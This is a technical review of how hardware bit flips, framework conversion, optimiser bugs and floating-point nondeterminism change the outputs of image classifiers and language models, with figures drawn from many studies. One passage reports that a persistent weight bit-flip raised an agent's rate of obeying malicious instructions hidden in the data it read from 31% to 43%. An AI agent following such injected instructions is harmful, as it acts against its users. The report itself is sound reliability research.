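Several groups have injected faults into language models since 2025. Sun, Coalson and colleagues made more than 13 million injections for *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (2025), flipping bits in weights and computation results. Huang and colleagues did the same with 13 tasks. Chai, Liu and colleagues worked closer to the hardware in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), flipping bits in the registers that GPU instructions use. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026).

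| Study | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One or two bits in a result, or two bits in a weight | Scores fell by 2.28% on average and 13.09% at worst |
| Huang and colleagues | One bit in a result or a weight | Accuracy on a task, averaged over three models, fell by up to 5 points |
| Chai and colleagues | One bit in a register | 21.7% of runs crashed or gave a different output |
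| Rubey and colleagues | Two bits in a weight | Accuracy on smart-home tasks fell from 75.6% to 71.4% |

Sun and colleagues and Rubey and colleagues flipped two bits in a weight because ECC would normally correct one.

Most visible failures in the register experiments were crashes. Programs also use registers to calculate memory addresses, and a wrong address often stops the program. In a separate set of 18,000 single flips, Chai and colleagues found only 200 silent corruptions, about 1%, even though they counted any changed token as a corruption. Of the 200, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from data read from or written to the wrong address. In one case, a flip turned 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10^37.

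Flipping the highest exponent bit did by far the most damage in all three studies that compared bit positions. Chai and colleagues found that it changed the output silently in up to about 24% of runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi model on one set of yes-or-no questions was 63% when they flipped the highest exponent bit (bit 14 in fp16, the format they used) and at least 80% when they flipped any other bit.

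The number format matters for the same reason. Sun et al. and Huang et al. both found that bf16 was the most fragile format. When Sun et al. flipped two bits in a weight, versions of Qwen2.5-7B with weights compressed to 4 or 8 bits kept nearly all of their performance. Companies usually compress models to save memory, so the added resilience requires no extra work.

The studies agree less about which layers are most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found that the last layers were vulnerable, and that their weakest part was the step that compresses a layer's wide intermediate result back to its normal size. Chai and colleagues also found a weak point at the end of the model, in the output layer that scores each possible next token. Huang and colleagues saw little harm from errors in early layers, but in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the first layer had an error rate of nearly 30%. Part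 of the difference may be in what they measured, because a changed token doesn't always make an answer wrong. A company that wants to protect only some layers would have to test its own model.

The damage also depends on the task. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, scores fell by 1.65% on average for multiple-choice questions and 3.2% for tasks in which the model writes text. When a model writes text, one wrong token can affect the rest. In one maths problem, a plus sign became a minus sign in the second step, and the final answer was wrong.

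A fault can produce obvious nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over, or a fluent answer with a mistake. On maths problems, most of the wrong answers were fluent, except those from Qwen2.5-7B with flipped weights, which were more often nonsense. Huang and colleagues also saw a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese.

### Flips that last and flips that pass

A bit flip during a computation usually affects one request, but a flip in a stored weight can affect every request until an operator reloads the model. At ten requests a second, that is up to 864,000 requests a day.

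An error from a flipped weight also spreads further within a single request than an error in a computed result. Sun and colleagues traced both kinds of error through a model. A layer multiplies each weight by an activation from every token, so one wrong weight corrupts a column of the layer's output. An error in a computed result starts with one token, and the next normalisation step may absorb it before it reaches other tokens.

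When a model gives a single short answer, a passing error in a computation can do more harm than a lasting error in a weight. When Huang and colleagues injected faults while the model was producing its first token, average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 83.7% to 79.5% with a computation error and to 83.1% with a weight error. Weight errors did more harm when the faults were injected during the prefill stage of a programming task, which required a long answer. Accuracy fell from 42.4% to 40.2% with a computation error and to 38.2% with a weight error, which kept affecting each new token.

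Errors in the KV cache, which holds the context of a conversation, persist as long as the model uses that context but don't change the weights that other conversations use. Bit flips in the cache lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.8 points in the three models that Huang and colleagues tested.

Mixture-of-experts models leave many weights unused for each token, so a flip in an inactive expert has no effect on that token. The router that chooses the experts is more sensitive. When Sun and colleagues flipped bits in the router's weights during translation, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials, and at least one output token changed in about 37%. Huang and colleagues note that routers contain less than 0.1% of a model's weights, so a random flip rarely lands there.

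When a bit flip changes a model's weight, an agent running on that model uses the wrong weight at every step of a task, but it can sometimes correct the resulting errors. Rubey and colleagues ran 6,814 trials, including more than 4,300 with flipped weights. When a fault made Qwen3.6-27B send a badly formed command to a tool, the agent still completed the task about a quarter of the time. It recovered by trying again, either after finding that nothing had changed or after comparing its command with the required format.

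Runs in which the model repeated one token until it reached its length limit never recovered. On the smart-home tasks, the average output was 51% longer with faults than without them. Across all the benchmarks, runs with endless repetition accounted for 96% of the extra text.

After a bit flip, a model can pass an accuracy test and still be less safe. Rubey and colleagues took one flip that had caused an agent to obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it was reading, kept it in place, and ran the whole benchmark again. The share of successful attacks rose from 31% to 43%, while the share of tasks the agent completed went from 56% to 58%. They chose this flip because it had already caused a failure, so it isn't typical. Across all their random flips, the attack success rate of the same model hardly changed.

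### A flip in real GPU memory

Injection studies change numbers in software, which leaves open whether flips in physical memory do the same harm. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, University of Toronto, 2025) tested this by deliberately causing bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. A single flip reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. SecurityWeek reports that the models were image classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, so random guessing would also score 0.1%.

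The researchers were trying to do damage, so their result is closer to a worst case than to the average effect of an accidental flip. It still shows that flipping one bit in ordinary GPU memory can make a model useless.

Turning on the card's ECC reduces the risk but slows inference by up to 10%, similar to the slowdown Meta accepted on its own chip. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack does not affect newer GPUs such as the H100, because their memory chips have built-in error correction. However, ECC is designed for accidental errors, and *GPUThor* (2026) concludes that it is not a secure defence against deliberate ones.

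In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues consider language models particularly vulnerable on old or low-powered hardware, which often lacks error correction and may also be wearing out.

### Why wrong answers can go unnoticed

Engineers can catch some errors during training by watching the loss, although many don't show up there. They can't compute a loss on a deployed model's answers, because nobody has the right answer to a user's question in advance.

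Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so two healthy runs of the same prompt can give different answers. Huang et al. and Sun et al. both had to turn this randomness off before they could tell whether a fault had changed an answer. A service normally runs each request only once, so it has no second answer to compare. A user who gets a wrong answer will probably assume the model made an ordinary mistake.

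Even a service that could grade its answers would need many graded answers to detect a fault. Suppose a fault lowers a server's accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4%, the average effect in the smart-home tests. An engineer would need about 800 graded answers from that server to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop of 0.4 points would take about 80,000. The engineer would also have to check each server separately, because a drop of 4.2 points on one server in 1,000 lowers the overall accuracy by only 0.004 points.

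Meta says that automatic monitors catch large deviations caused by faults more easily than small ones, which need extensive debugging that can involve hundreds of engineers. The affected cluster has to stay out of service until the engineers find the faulty machine.

Most flips do nothing, which is the strongest reason not to worry about them. Only about 1% of the register flips silently changed the output. Particle strikes are also rare on the ground, as the estimate for Google's Trillium showed. Errors this rare, each affecting one request, will not noticeably worsen a model that already gets a quarter of its answers wrong. Lasting faults, such as a flipped weight in memory without ECC or a defective chip that stays in service for weeks, are more worrying. An average over random flips is a poor guide to their effects, because the same fault can harm thousands of users.

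Some checks are fast enough to run during normal service. Huang and colleagues produce the first token twice and start again if the two copies differ. This caught 82% of the harmful computation errors and lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.4%. They also estimate that checksums on about 31% of the matrix-multiplication work would prevent 80–90% of the accuracy loss. Neither method reliably detects a bit flip in a weight, because both copies of the token would use the same wrong weight, and a checksum computed from that weight would match the wrong result.

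A check for lasting faults needs a record of how the model behaves when the hardware is working correctly. Meta has developed a check called Dr. DNA, which looks for unusual patterns in a model's activations. In tests on ten models, it detected an average of 95% of silent corruptions and added less than 2.5% to the response time. Meta still considers such monitoring costly at its scale and suggests applying it to a sample of requests.

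Another option is to run the same request on a separate, trusted system. *Ekka*, an ICML paper, describes a tool that does this to find silent software errors in systems that serve language models. The same comparison could reveal a hardware fault, provided the trusted system runs on different hardware and someone has already noticed that the answers look wrong.

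## Converting image classifiers from one framework to another

A model can also give wrong answers on chips without faults if its weights or operations changed before it was deployed. Developers often train a model in one framework and run it in another. An iPhone app may need the model in CoreML, Apple's format, while an Android app may use TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), Google's framework for small devices. In *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (2023), Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues surveyed 92 engineers, who gave other reasons for converting models. One found PyTorch too big for a web browser, and another wanted to use existing models in a program written in Elixir, a language that few AI frameworks support.

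Compilers for specialised chips also have to read models from many frameworks. *Reusing Deep Learning Models* (2024) explains how a common format such as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) makes this easier. Connecting five frameworks to six kinds of chip would take 30 direct converters, but only 11 adapters to a shared format. The drawback is that a model may pass through two or three translations before it runs.

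### What a converter does

A framework represents a model as a graph, in which each node is an operation and the connections carry tensors. Jajal and colleagues divide the work of a typical ONNX converter into five stages:

1. **Loading.** The converter reads the model's graph. PyTorch builds its graph while the program runs, so the converter runs the model on a sample input and records the operations.
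2. **Node conversion.** It replaces each operation with one or more ONNX operations and carries over the weights and settings.
3. **Optimisation.** It merges some operations and removes others that have no effect on the output.
4. **Export.** It writes the result to a file.
5. **Validation.** It checks that the file follows the ONNX rules, and it may also compare the new model's outputs with the original's.

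Node conversion is difficult because the source and target operations don't match one to one. For example, PyTorch's `torch.max` can return both the largest number in each row and its position. The ONNX version needs two operations, ReduceMax for the number and ArgMax for the position.

### Thirty-six conversions

In *DeltaNN* (2023), researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Glasgow, including Nikolaos Louloudakis and Ajitha Rajan, measured how often conversion changes a model's answers. They tested three widely used image classifiers, MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3. They took each classifier in four frameworks (TensorFlow, TFLite, Keras and PyTorch) and converted each version to the other three frameworks, for a total of 36 conversions. They also varied the compiler's optimisation settings and ran models on four GPU devices.

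Eleven of the 36 conversions crashed. Another 15 produced a model that ran but labelled some images differently from the original. In 11 of those 15, more than 35% of the labels changed, and in the worst case all of them did. By contrast, changing the compiler's optimisation level changed no labels.

A changed label can be a correction, since the original model makes mistakes too, but if enough labels change, accuracy must fall. One conversion of MobileNetV2 between PyTorch and Keras changed 83% of labels (the researchers' papers differ on which framework was the original). MobileNetV2 normally labels about 72% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Even if all the unchanged labels (17%) were right and the conversion corrected all the original model's mistakes (28%), the converted model's accuracy would be only about 45%.

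### How a conversion goes wrong

*FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) sorts conversion faults into six types: those involving image preprocessing, image size, tensor layout, weights, settings such as padding, and graph structure.

Image preparation often happens in separate code that the converter does not process. Many TensorFlow classifiers take pixel values between −1 and 1. For PyTorch's standard ImageNet models, the preparation code subtracts each colour's average and divides by its standard deviation, so a black pixel's red value becomes about −2.1 and a white pixel's about 2.2. If a developer moves a model and uses the new framework's usual preparation code, the model receives images with the wrong contrast and brightness.

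Colour order causes a similar problem. Most models take colour values in the order red, green, blue, but OpenCV, a common image library, loads them as blue, green, red. The model then processes a strongly red pixel, (200, 10, 30), as the strongly blue (30, 10, 200). The array has the same shape either way, so the framework doesn't report an error.

Frameworks also arrange tensors differently in memory. TensorFlow usually stores all three colours of one pixel together, while PyTorch stores all the red values, then all the green, then all the blue. For example, TensorFlow would store two reddish pixels, (200, 10, 30) and (190, 20, 40), as 200, 10, 30, 190, 20, 40. If a converter relabels the dimensions without moving the numbers, PyTorch reads 200 and 10 as the red values, 30 and 190 as the green, and 20 and 40 as the blue. The second pixel becomes (10, 190, 40), which is green.

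Padding adds zeros around an image so that a filter can reach its edges. When TensorFlow's "same" padding needs an odd number of zeros, it puts the extra one at the end, whereas PyTorch's usual setting adds the same number of zeros to both sides. Suppose a filter sums three neighbouring numbers and moves two places at a time along the row 1, 2, 3, 4. TensorFlow adds one zero at the end and gets 6 and 7. PyTorch adds one zero on each side and gets 3 and 9. Both outputs contain two numbers, so the next layer accepts either.

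A converter can also introduce errors when a model relies on a default setting that differs between frameworks. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance recorded in training and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The default ε is 0.001 in Keras and 0.00001 in PyTorch. If the converter drops the original value and the new framework uses its own default, a channel with a variance of 0.001 comes out about 40% too large when converted from Keras to PyTorch, or about 30% too small in the other direction. Channels with a variance near 1 hardly change.

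Some operations have no equivalent in the target format. One engineer in the survey by Jajal and colleagues complained that ONNX didn't support Fourier layers, and another had rebuilt models from basic tensor operations so they would convert. A missing operation usually stops the conversion, so engineers notice it. A substitute that behaves slightly differently is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed.

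Finally, the converter can alter the weights. *DeltaNN* describes a conversion of InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TFLite in which small errors in the weights changed a predicted label from "scooter" to "moped". Such errors matter most when two labels have similar scores. Louloudakis and colleagues traced the fault to a conversion tool, but they name two different tools as its source, so it is unclear which one was responsible.

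### The wrong image size, without a warning

Louloudakis and colleagues describe a converted model that had the wrong input size. It loaded and ran without any warnings, but 37% of its labels differed from the original model's.

The design of many image classifiers explains how this can happen. Their convolutional layers use sliding filters, which work on images of almost any size. A typical classifier reduces the image 32-fold in each direction, so 224 by 224 pixels become a 7 by 7 grid, and 256 by 256 become 8 by 8. The network then averages each feature over the whole grid, so the final layer receives a list of the same length in both cases.

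The features in that list are different, however, because objects appear larger or smaller than in training and the filters respond to them differently. A developer who tries the converted model on a few easy pictures may see only correct labels, because nearly two-thirds of the labels haven't changed. If each picture had an independent 37% chance of a new label, a developer who tested three pictures would miss the fault a quarter of the time, and one who tested 20 would miss it about once in 10,000 tries.

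### Comparing the models layer by layer

Comparing the intermediate results of the original and converted models can show which part of the conversion failed, which a wrong label alone doesn't reveal. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) made this comparison between TensorFlow and CNTK, a framework from Microsoft. After the first activation layer, the two versions of a model differed only slightly. By the last layer with weights, the difference was obvious, and the same image got the label 0 in TensorFlow and 8 in CNTK.

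If both versions receive the same input and agree up to the ninth layer, but disagree at the tenth, the fault is probably in the tenth. Later layers may be correct and still give different results because their inputs differ. ByteDance's SDCHunter finds defective GPUs in much the same way, but it can require identical bits, while a comparison between two frameworks has to allow for rounding differences.

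Louloudakis and colleagues built a tool that automatically finds and repairs faults introduced by conversion. It compares how the original and converted models prepare their input, then uses differences in the layers' outputs, weights and settings to locate possible faults. It changes the converted model to match the original, for example by copying the original weights into a suspected layer, and checks whether the two models' labels now agree. It repeats this for each image and suspected fault until no label differences remain or it has no more repairs to try. For InceptionV3, restoring the original weights removed all the label differences.

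The tool repaired 12 of the 15 faulty conversions completely and greatly improved two more. It fixed 462 of the 755 faults it suspected, or 61%. The tool does not always need to fix every suspected fault to repair a conversion, because a conversion can contain many of them and the labels can match again before all are fixed.

The method assumes that the converted model should reproduce the original model's outputs. It also requires a working copy of the original, which someone who downloads a converted file may not have.

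### What breaks in ONNX converters

Jajal and colleagues studied failures that users had reported to developers. They took 200 resolved reports from GitHub, half about PyTorch's ONNX converter and half about TensorFlow's, and worked out where each failure occurred:

| Stage | Failures |
|---|---|
| Loading | 11 |
| Node conversion | 148 |
| Optimisation | 19 |
| Export | 1 |
| Validation | 3 |
| Unclear | 18 |

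Node conversion accounted for 74% of the failures, which fits the difficulty of matching operations between frameworks. In 112 cases (56%) the converter crashed. In 65 (33%) it produced a valid file, but the model behaved incorrectly. Most of the remaining reports concerned slow conversion or installation problems, or described no symptoms.

Crashes came mainly from incompatible software versions and from mishandled operations or number types. Mishandled operations and number types also caused 30 of the 65 wrong models, and errors in the converter's own logic caused another 13. Logic errors were three times as common in the TensorFlow converter as in the PyTorch one. Jajal and colleagues suggest the reason may be that PyTorch's own engineers maintain its converter, while the ONNX team maintains TensorFlow's and may know less about how that framework behaves.

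These figures cover only reported failures, so they don't show how likely a conversion is to fail. They probably also understate the share of wrong models, because a wrong answer is easier to miss than a crash and so less likely to be reported.

The survey gives only a rough idea of how common problems are, because only about 4% of the people invited took part, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. About 42% of the engineers used ONNX, and a similar share used no conversion tools. Of the 54 who answered the question about ONNX problems, 32 said they commonly had them. Nineteen of those 32 mentioned crashes, and the same number mentioned differences in performance between the original and converted models.

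### Most real models convert accurately

The same researchers then tested the converters directly, and the results were much better. They collected 1,761 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face that existed in both PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, and tried to convert both versions of each to ONNX. Of the 3,522 attempts, 798 failed in Hugging Face's own software before reaching the converters, and 131 failed during conversion or while loading the new file. Of the 2,593 converted models that ran, only 20 (0.8%) gave outputs that differed from the original's by more than 10^−7.

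That limit is very strict. Neighbouring fp32 numbers between 1 and 2 are about 1.2 × 10^−7 apart, so any output of 1 or more had to match exactly. There is no agreed standard for an acceptable difference. NNSmith, a tool that generates artificial models for testing, allows 10^−3, which is 10,000 times that limit.

Jajal and colleagues used NNSmith to generate 3,544 artificial models with unusual combinations of operations, and these exposed far more faults. Only 263 of the artificial TensorFlow models converted and ran, and 220 of them gave different outputs. For PyTorch, 100 out of 981 did. Almost all the mismatched models contained a sequence of operations that never appeared in a correctly converted model, although the individual operations were common in both groups. The converters' test suites contained very few of these sequences. A developer can therefore expect a standard design to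 convert well, but has less reason to expect this of a new design.

*DeltaNN* found changed labels in 15 of 36 conversions, a far higher rate than the 0.8% for real models. The rates differ partly because the two studies tested different things. Jajal and colleagues converted models into ONNX and fed both versions the same prepared input, so their test could not reveal mistakes in image preparation. Moving a model from PyTorch to Keras can also involve a second converter that reads the ONNX file, and converters from ONNX have far fewer users to find their faults. *DeltaNN* also covered only three classifiers, so one recurring fault could affect a large share of its results.

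An earlier comparison, *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022), supports the more favourable view. It found negligible changes in accuracy after conversion to ONNX and CoreML, with ONNX closer to the original, but some individual inputs got different labels. Average accuracy can hide such changes. If conversion makes 50 correct labels wrong and 50 wrong labels right, accuracy stays the same even though 100 labels have changed. This matters if another program relies on the old behaviour, or if the developer approved the model based on particular test cases.

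### Newer tests of optimisers and compilers

After a model is converted successfully, other software usually rewrites it to run faster. Louloudakis and Rajan (2025), in *DiTOX*, tested the ONNX Optimizer, the standard tool for simplifying ONNX graphs, on 130 models. The optimizer has 47 rewriting steps, or passes. The researchers ran each model before and after optimisation. If the outputs differed or something crashed, they applied the passes one at a time to find the one responsible.

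With the default settings, 12 of the 130 models (9.2%) either crashed the optimiser or were invalid after optimisation. Among the 93 image classifiers, 28 had changes in some of their lower-ranked labels, but the top label never changed. The largest difference was in a version of ResNet50, where the ten highest-ranked labels differed for 13% of images. Many applications use only the top label and would be unaffected by these differences.

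Louloudakis and Rajan found that two versions of the object detector YOLOv3 still recognised the same objects after optimisation, but placed some of the boxes around them differently. The average overlap between old and new boxes fell to about 85%. This could affect a vehicle or robot that uses the box to judge an object's position. The seven text models were almost unchanged, mainly because there was little in them for the optimiser to rewrite.

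The team identified 15 bugs, 14 of them new. One silently upgraded older models to a newer version of the ONNX format, which changed the outputs of many of them. Another was in a pass that merges batch normalisation into the preceding convolution. If the convolution computes wx + b and the normalisation has a mean μ, a scale γ and a shift β, the merged layer should use:

w′ = γw / √(σ² + ε)

b′ = γ(b − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

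A single convolution with w′ and b′ gives the same result as the two original operations, apart from rounding, and takes less computation. But in EfficientNet-Lite4, the pass left the formula in the graph as separate operations. The optimised model was more complicated than it should have been, and about 1% of its top-ten lists changed.

*Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports a search for bugs in TVM, a compiler that prepares models for many kinds of chip, and in ONNX Runtime, a program commonly used to run ONNX files. In two weeks of automatic testing, the researchers found 56 previously unknown bugs, 40 of them in TVM. Developers had confirmed 42 and fixed 24 by the time of the paper. One fix required changes to more than 600 lines of code. The tests target unusual cases, so the number of bugs doesn't show how many users they affect.

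The choice of chip can also affect how much damage a fault does. In *Exploring Robustness of Image Recognition Models on Hardware Accelerators*, Louloudakis, Gibson and Cano put faults into the code of image classifiers and ran them on several devices. Changes to layers, number types or inputs caused severe errors or crashes consistently across the devices, while the effects of faults in conditional operations varied between them. A developer who tests on a desktop GPU would probably catch the consistent faults, but might miss some of those in conditional operations until the model runs on a phone.

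Testing each operation separately takes fewer resources than testing whole models. A post on PyTorch's forum introduces *Opdiff*, a tool that runs hundreds of PyTorch operations through ONNX Runtime, CoreML and other systems and compares the results. It can detect operations that export successfully but fail when run. It would miss some faults, though, because they appear only when operations or optimisations are combined. Of the 33 confirmed optimisation bugs in TVM and ONNX Runtime, five involved more than one optimisation, and the mismatches in artificial ONNX models followed particular sequences of operations that were harmless individually.

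## One language model on different GPUs and providers

A language model can write different text even when nobody has converted it or changed its weights. Its score for each possible next token comes from long sums, and a different GPU, a second GPU or a busier server may change the order of addition, which can change the rounding. These rounding differences remain even when the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of token, is set to zero. Researchers often use this setting to try to prevent differences in the text, because it removes the deliberate randomness by making the program always pick the token with the highest score (greedy decoding).

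### How rounding changes the chosen token

Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if one token scores 20.05 and another 20.03, both scores round to 20.0 and the tokens tie. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reports that PyTorch breaks such ties by picking the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, while the program LMDeploy picks arbitrarily, depending on the timing of its parallel threads.

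Rounding can also enlarge a small difference. Suppose the second token's score comes out as 20.06 on one GPU and 20.07 on another. The halfway point between 20.0 and 20.125 is 20.0625, so the first GPU rounds the score down to 20.0, which ties with the first token, and the second GPU rounds it up to 20.125, which is higher than the first token's score. Numbers near 20 are about 0.016 apart in fp16 and about 0.000002 apart in fp32, so close scores usually stay distinct in those formats.

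*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs of the same model that produced the same text up to a point where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the texts differed from that word on. A token's probability is proportional to e^score, and 49.75/43.91 is 1.133, or e^0.125. The two words' scores therefore differed by 0.125 in the first run and were practically equal in the second. For scores between 16 and 32, 0.125 is a single bf16 step.

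Three things commonly change the order of addition:

- **GPU type.** Libraries use different kernels for different chips, and the chips' matrix circuits group the additions differently.
- **Number of GPUs.** When several GPUs share a layer, each computes part of every sum, and they then add the parts together. Four GPUs produce four partial sums where two GPUs produce two.
- **Batch size.** With many requests, each of the GPU's cores can compute whole sums by itself. With few requests, some cores would be idle, so the library may split each sum among several cores.

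### Twelve configurations of the same model

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS paper, Yuan and colleagues measured how much these changes matter. They tested two reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and two ordinary chat models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which varied the GPU type (NVIDIA A100 or L40S), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests).

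The tests included AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. These are the results for one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with the spreads given as standard deviations across the 12 configurations:

| Test and number format | Spread in accuracy (points) | Spread in answer length (tokens) | Problems with differing answers | Average token where answers first differed |
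|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, bf16 | 9.15 | 9,190 | 100% | 46 |
| AIME, fp16 | 5.74 | 5,990 | 100% | 430 |
| AIME, fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0% | None |
| MATH500, bf16 | 1.04 | 2,774 | 99.6% | 65 |
| MATH500, fp16 | 1.12 | 2,090 | 86% | 395 |
| MATH500, fp32 | 0.12 | 139 | 5.8% | 1,826 |

On the A100s alone, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in bf16, depending on the configuration, and always 13 in fp32. The average bf16 score was slightly above the fp32 score, so higher precision made the results repeatable but did not improve them.

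The spread on AIME is large partly because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, nearly every answer differed in wording, but accuracy changed by only about one point. The non-reasoning models varied less, by at most 1.9 points on AIME. Their answers are shorter, which gives them fewer opportunities to diverge. Yuan and colleagues also found that in reasoning models, the two most likely next tokens often have almost equal probabilities.

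Running everything in fp32 takes about twice as much memory and time as bf16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in bf16 and converts each layer's weights to fp32 just before using them. It needs 34% less memory than full fp32, or about a third more than bf16 if fp32 needs exactly double. It doesn't save computing time, because it still does the arithmetic in fp32. LayerCast's AIME score was equivalent to 13 solved problems in all six A100 configurations.

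Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers who can do more runs sample several answers to each problem and average the scores. The bf16 spread across six configurations was 1.7 points with 16 answers per AIME problem and 0.4 points with 64.

### Eighty answers to one question

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the hardware stays the same. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

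Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that outputs vary because a GPU's parallel threads add their results as they finish, in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues also refer to the threads' execution order, but the lab notes that the kernels language models normally use for inference don't add numbers this way. Multiplying the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time.

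The batch size changes with how busy the server is. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce the same answers. But users can't see or control the other requests, so to them the answers seem to vary at random. This can also happen on CPUs and TPUs.

A larger batch doesn't always change a model's output more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B, first alone, then in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and finally among 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of eight gave a different answer, starting at token 58.

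### The cost of batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of how many other requests the GPU is processing. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Three operations in a typical language model needed new kernels: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. The new matrix multiplication kernel used one configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Attention was harder because it adds up contributions from the whole conversation, and a GPU has to split a long conversation among its cores to process it quickly. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, but use a different number of pieces when the server is busier. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens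 always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

In a speed test with 1,000 short requests to Qwen3-8B, the standard software took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models.

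*LLM-42* (2026) argues that batch-invariant kernels are a poor fit for real services because they give up the optimisations in vendors' own kernels, and making them faster would take extensive work for each model and chip. It proposes generating text with ordinary fast kernels and verifying the tokens afterwards.

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different answers on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents ReproFuse, a system designed to produce identical bits across GPU types as well. It uses batch-invariant kernels and restricts the arithmetic to multiply-and-add instructions that follow the standard rounding rules.

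### Settings that outweigh rounding

Inference engines, the programs that run language models, differ in more than their kernels. Pape and colleagues ran five models on five engines and compared the results with those from a reference, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They used the same weights in fp16, one H100 GPU, greedy decoding and one request at a time. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with the reference and 61.9% with Ollama, an engine popular for running models on personal computers.

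The researchers then changed individual settings to find the causes. GPQA Diamond, the second test in these results, has 198 difficult science questions:

| Engine and change | Model and test | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, penalty for repeated tokens turned off | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | +11.67 |
| Ollama, extra start token removed | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | +8.34 |
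| LMDeploy, extra start token removed | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | +4.70 |
| Ollama, prefix caching turned off | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | +3.54 |
| llama.cpp, prefix caching turned off | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | −0.51 |
| LMDeploy, ties broken as in PyTorch | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | −3.54 |

The three largest effects came from default settings. Ollama lowered the scores of tokens the model had already used, which probably hurts performance in mathematics because solutions have to repeat numbers and symbols. Ollama and LMDeploy also added a start-of-text token to prompts that the researchers had already fully prepared.

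The remaining effects are numerical. Prefix caching reuses saved results for the beginning of a prompt, which splits the sums differently and so changes the rounding. Turning it off raised accuracy on one engine and slightly lowered it on another, and no numerical change that Pape and colleagues tested consistently raised or lowered accuracy. Users can correct a bad default once they know about it, but rounding differences are hard to eliminate without slowing the engine.

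### Testing providers of Kimi K2

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that these services differ in the precision of their weights, the length of text they accept and the safety filters around the model. Moonshot AI found that its open-weight model Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers and built a public test to check them, as it explains in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025).

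EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a test that sends Moonshot's standard prompts to a provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. The test focuses on tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to make other software do something, such as search the web. Its measures include whether the provider's model calls tools in the same cases as Moonshot's and whether the commands have a valid format.

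Early results varied widely between providers. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, the blogger ndurner cites a gap of up to 38.45 points in similarity to the official service. Another blogger, smitchaudhary, writes that providers have improved since the early tests.

Moonshot released a broader test with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the low scores that users had reported to incorrect sampling settings, which Moonshot's service now rejects. Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and other providers that these settings did not explain. One of the new test's six parts checks the settings, and the others cover reading text in images, understanding pictures, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot included the long answers because they reveal faults in the KV cache and damage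 from low-precision weights that short tests can miss.

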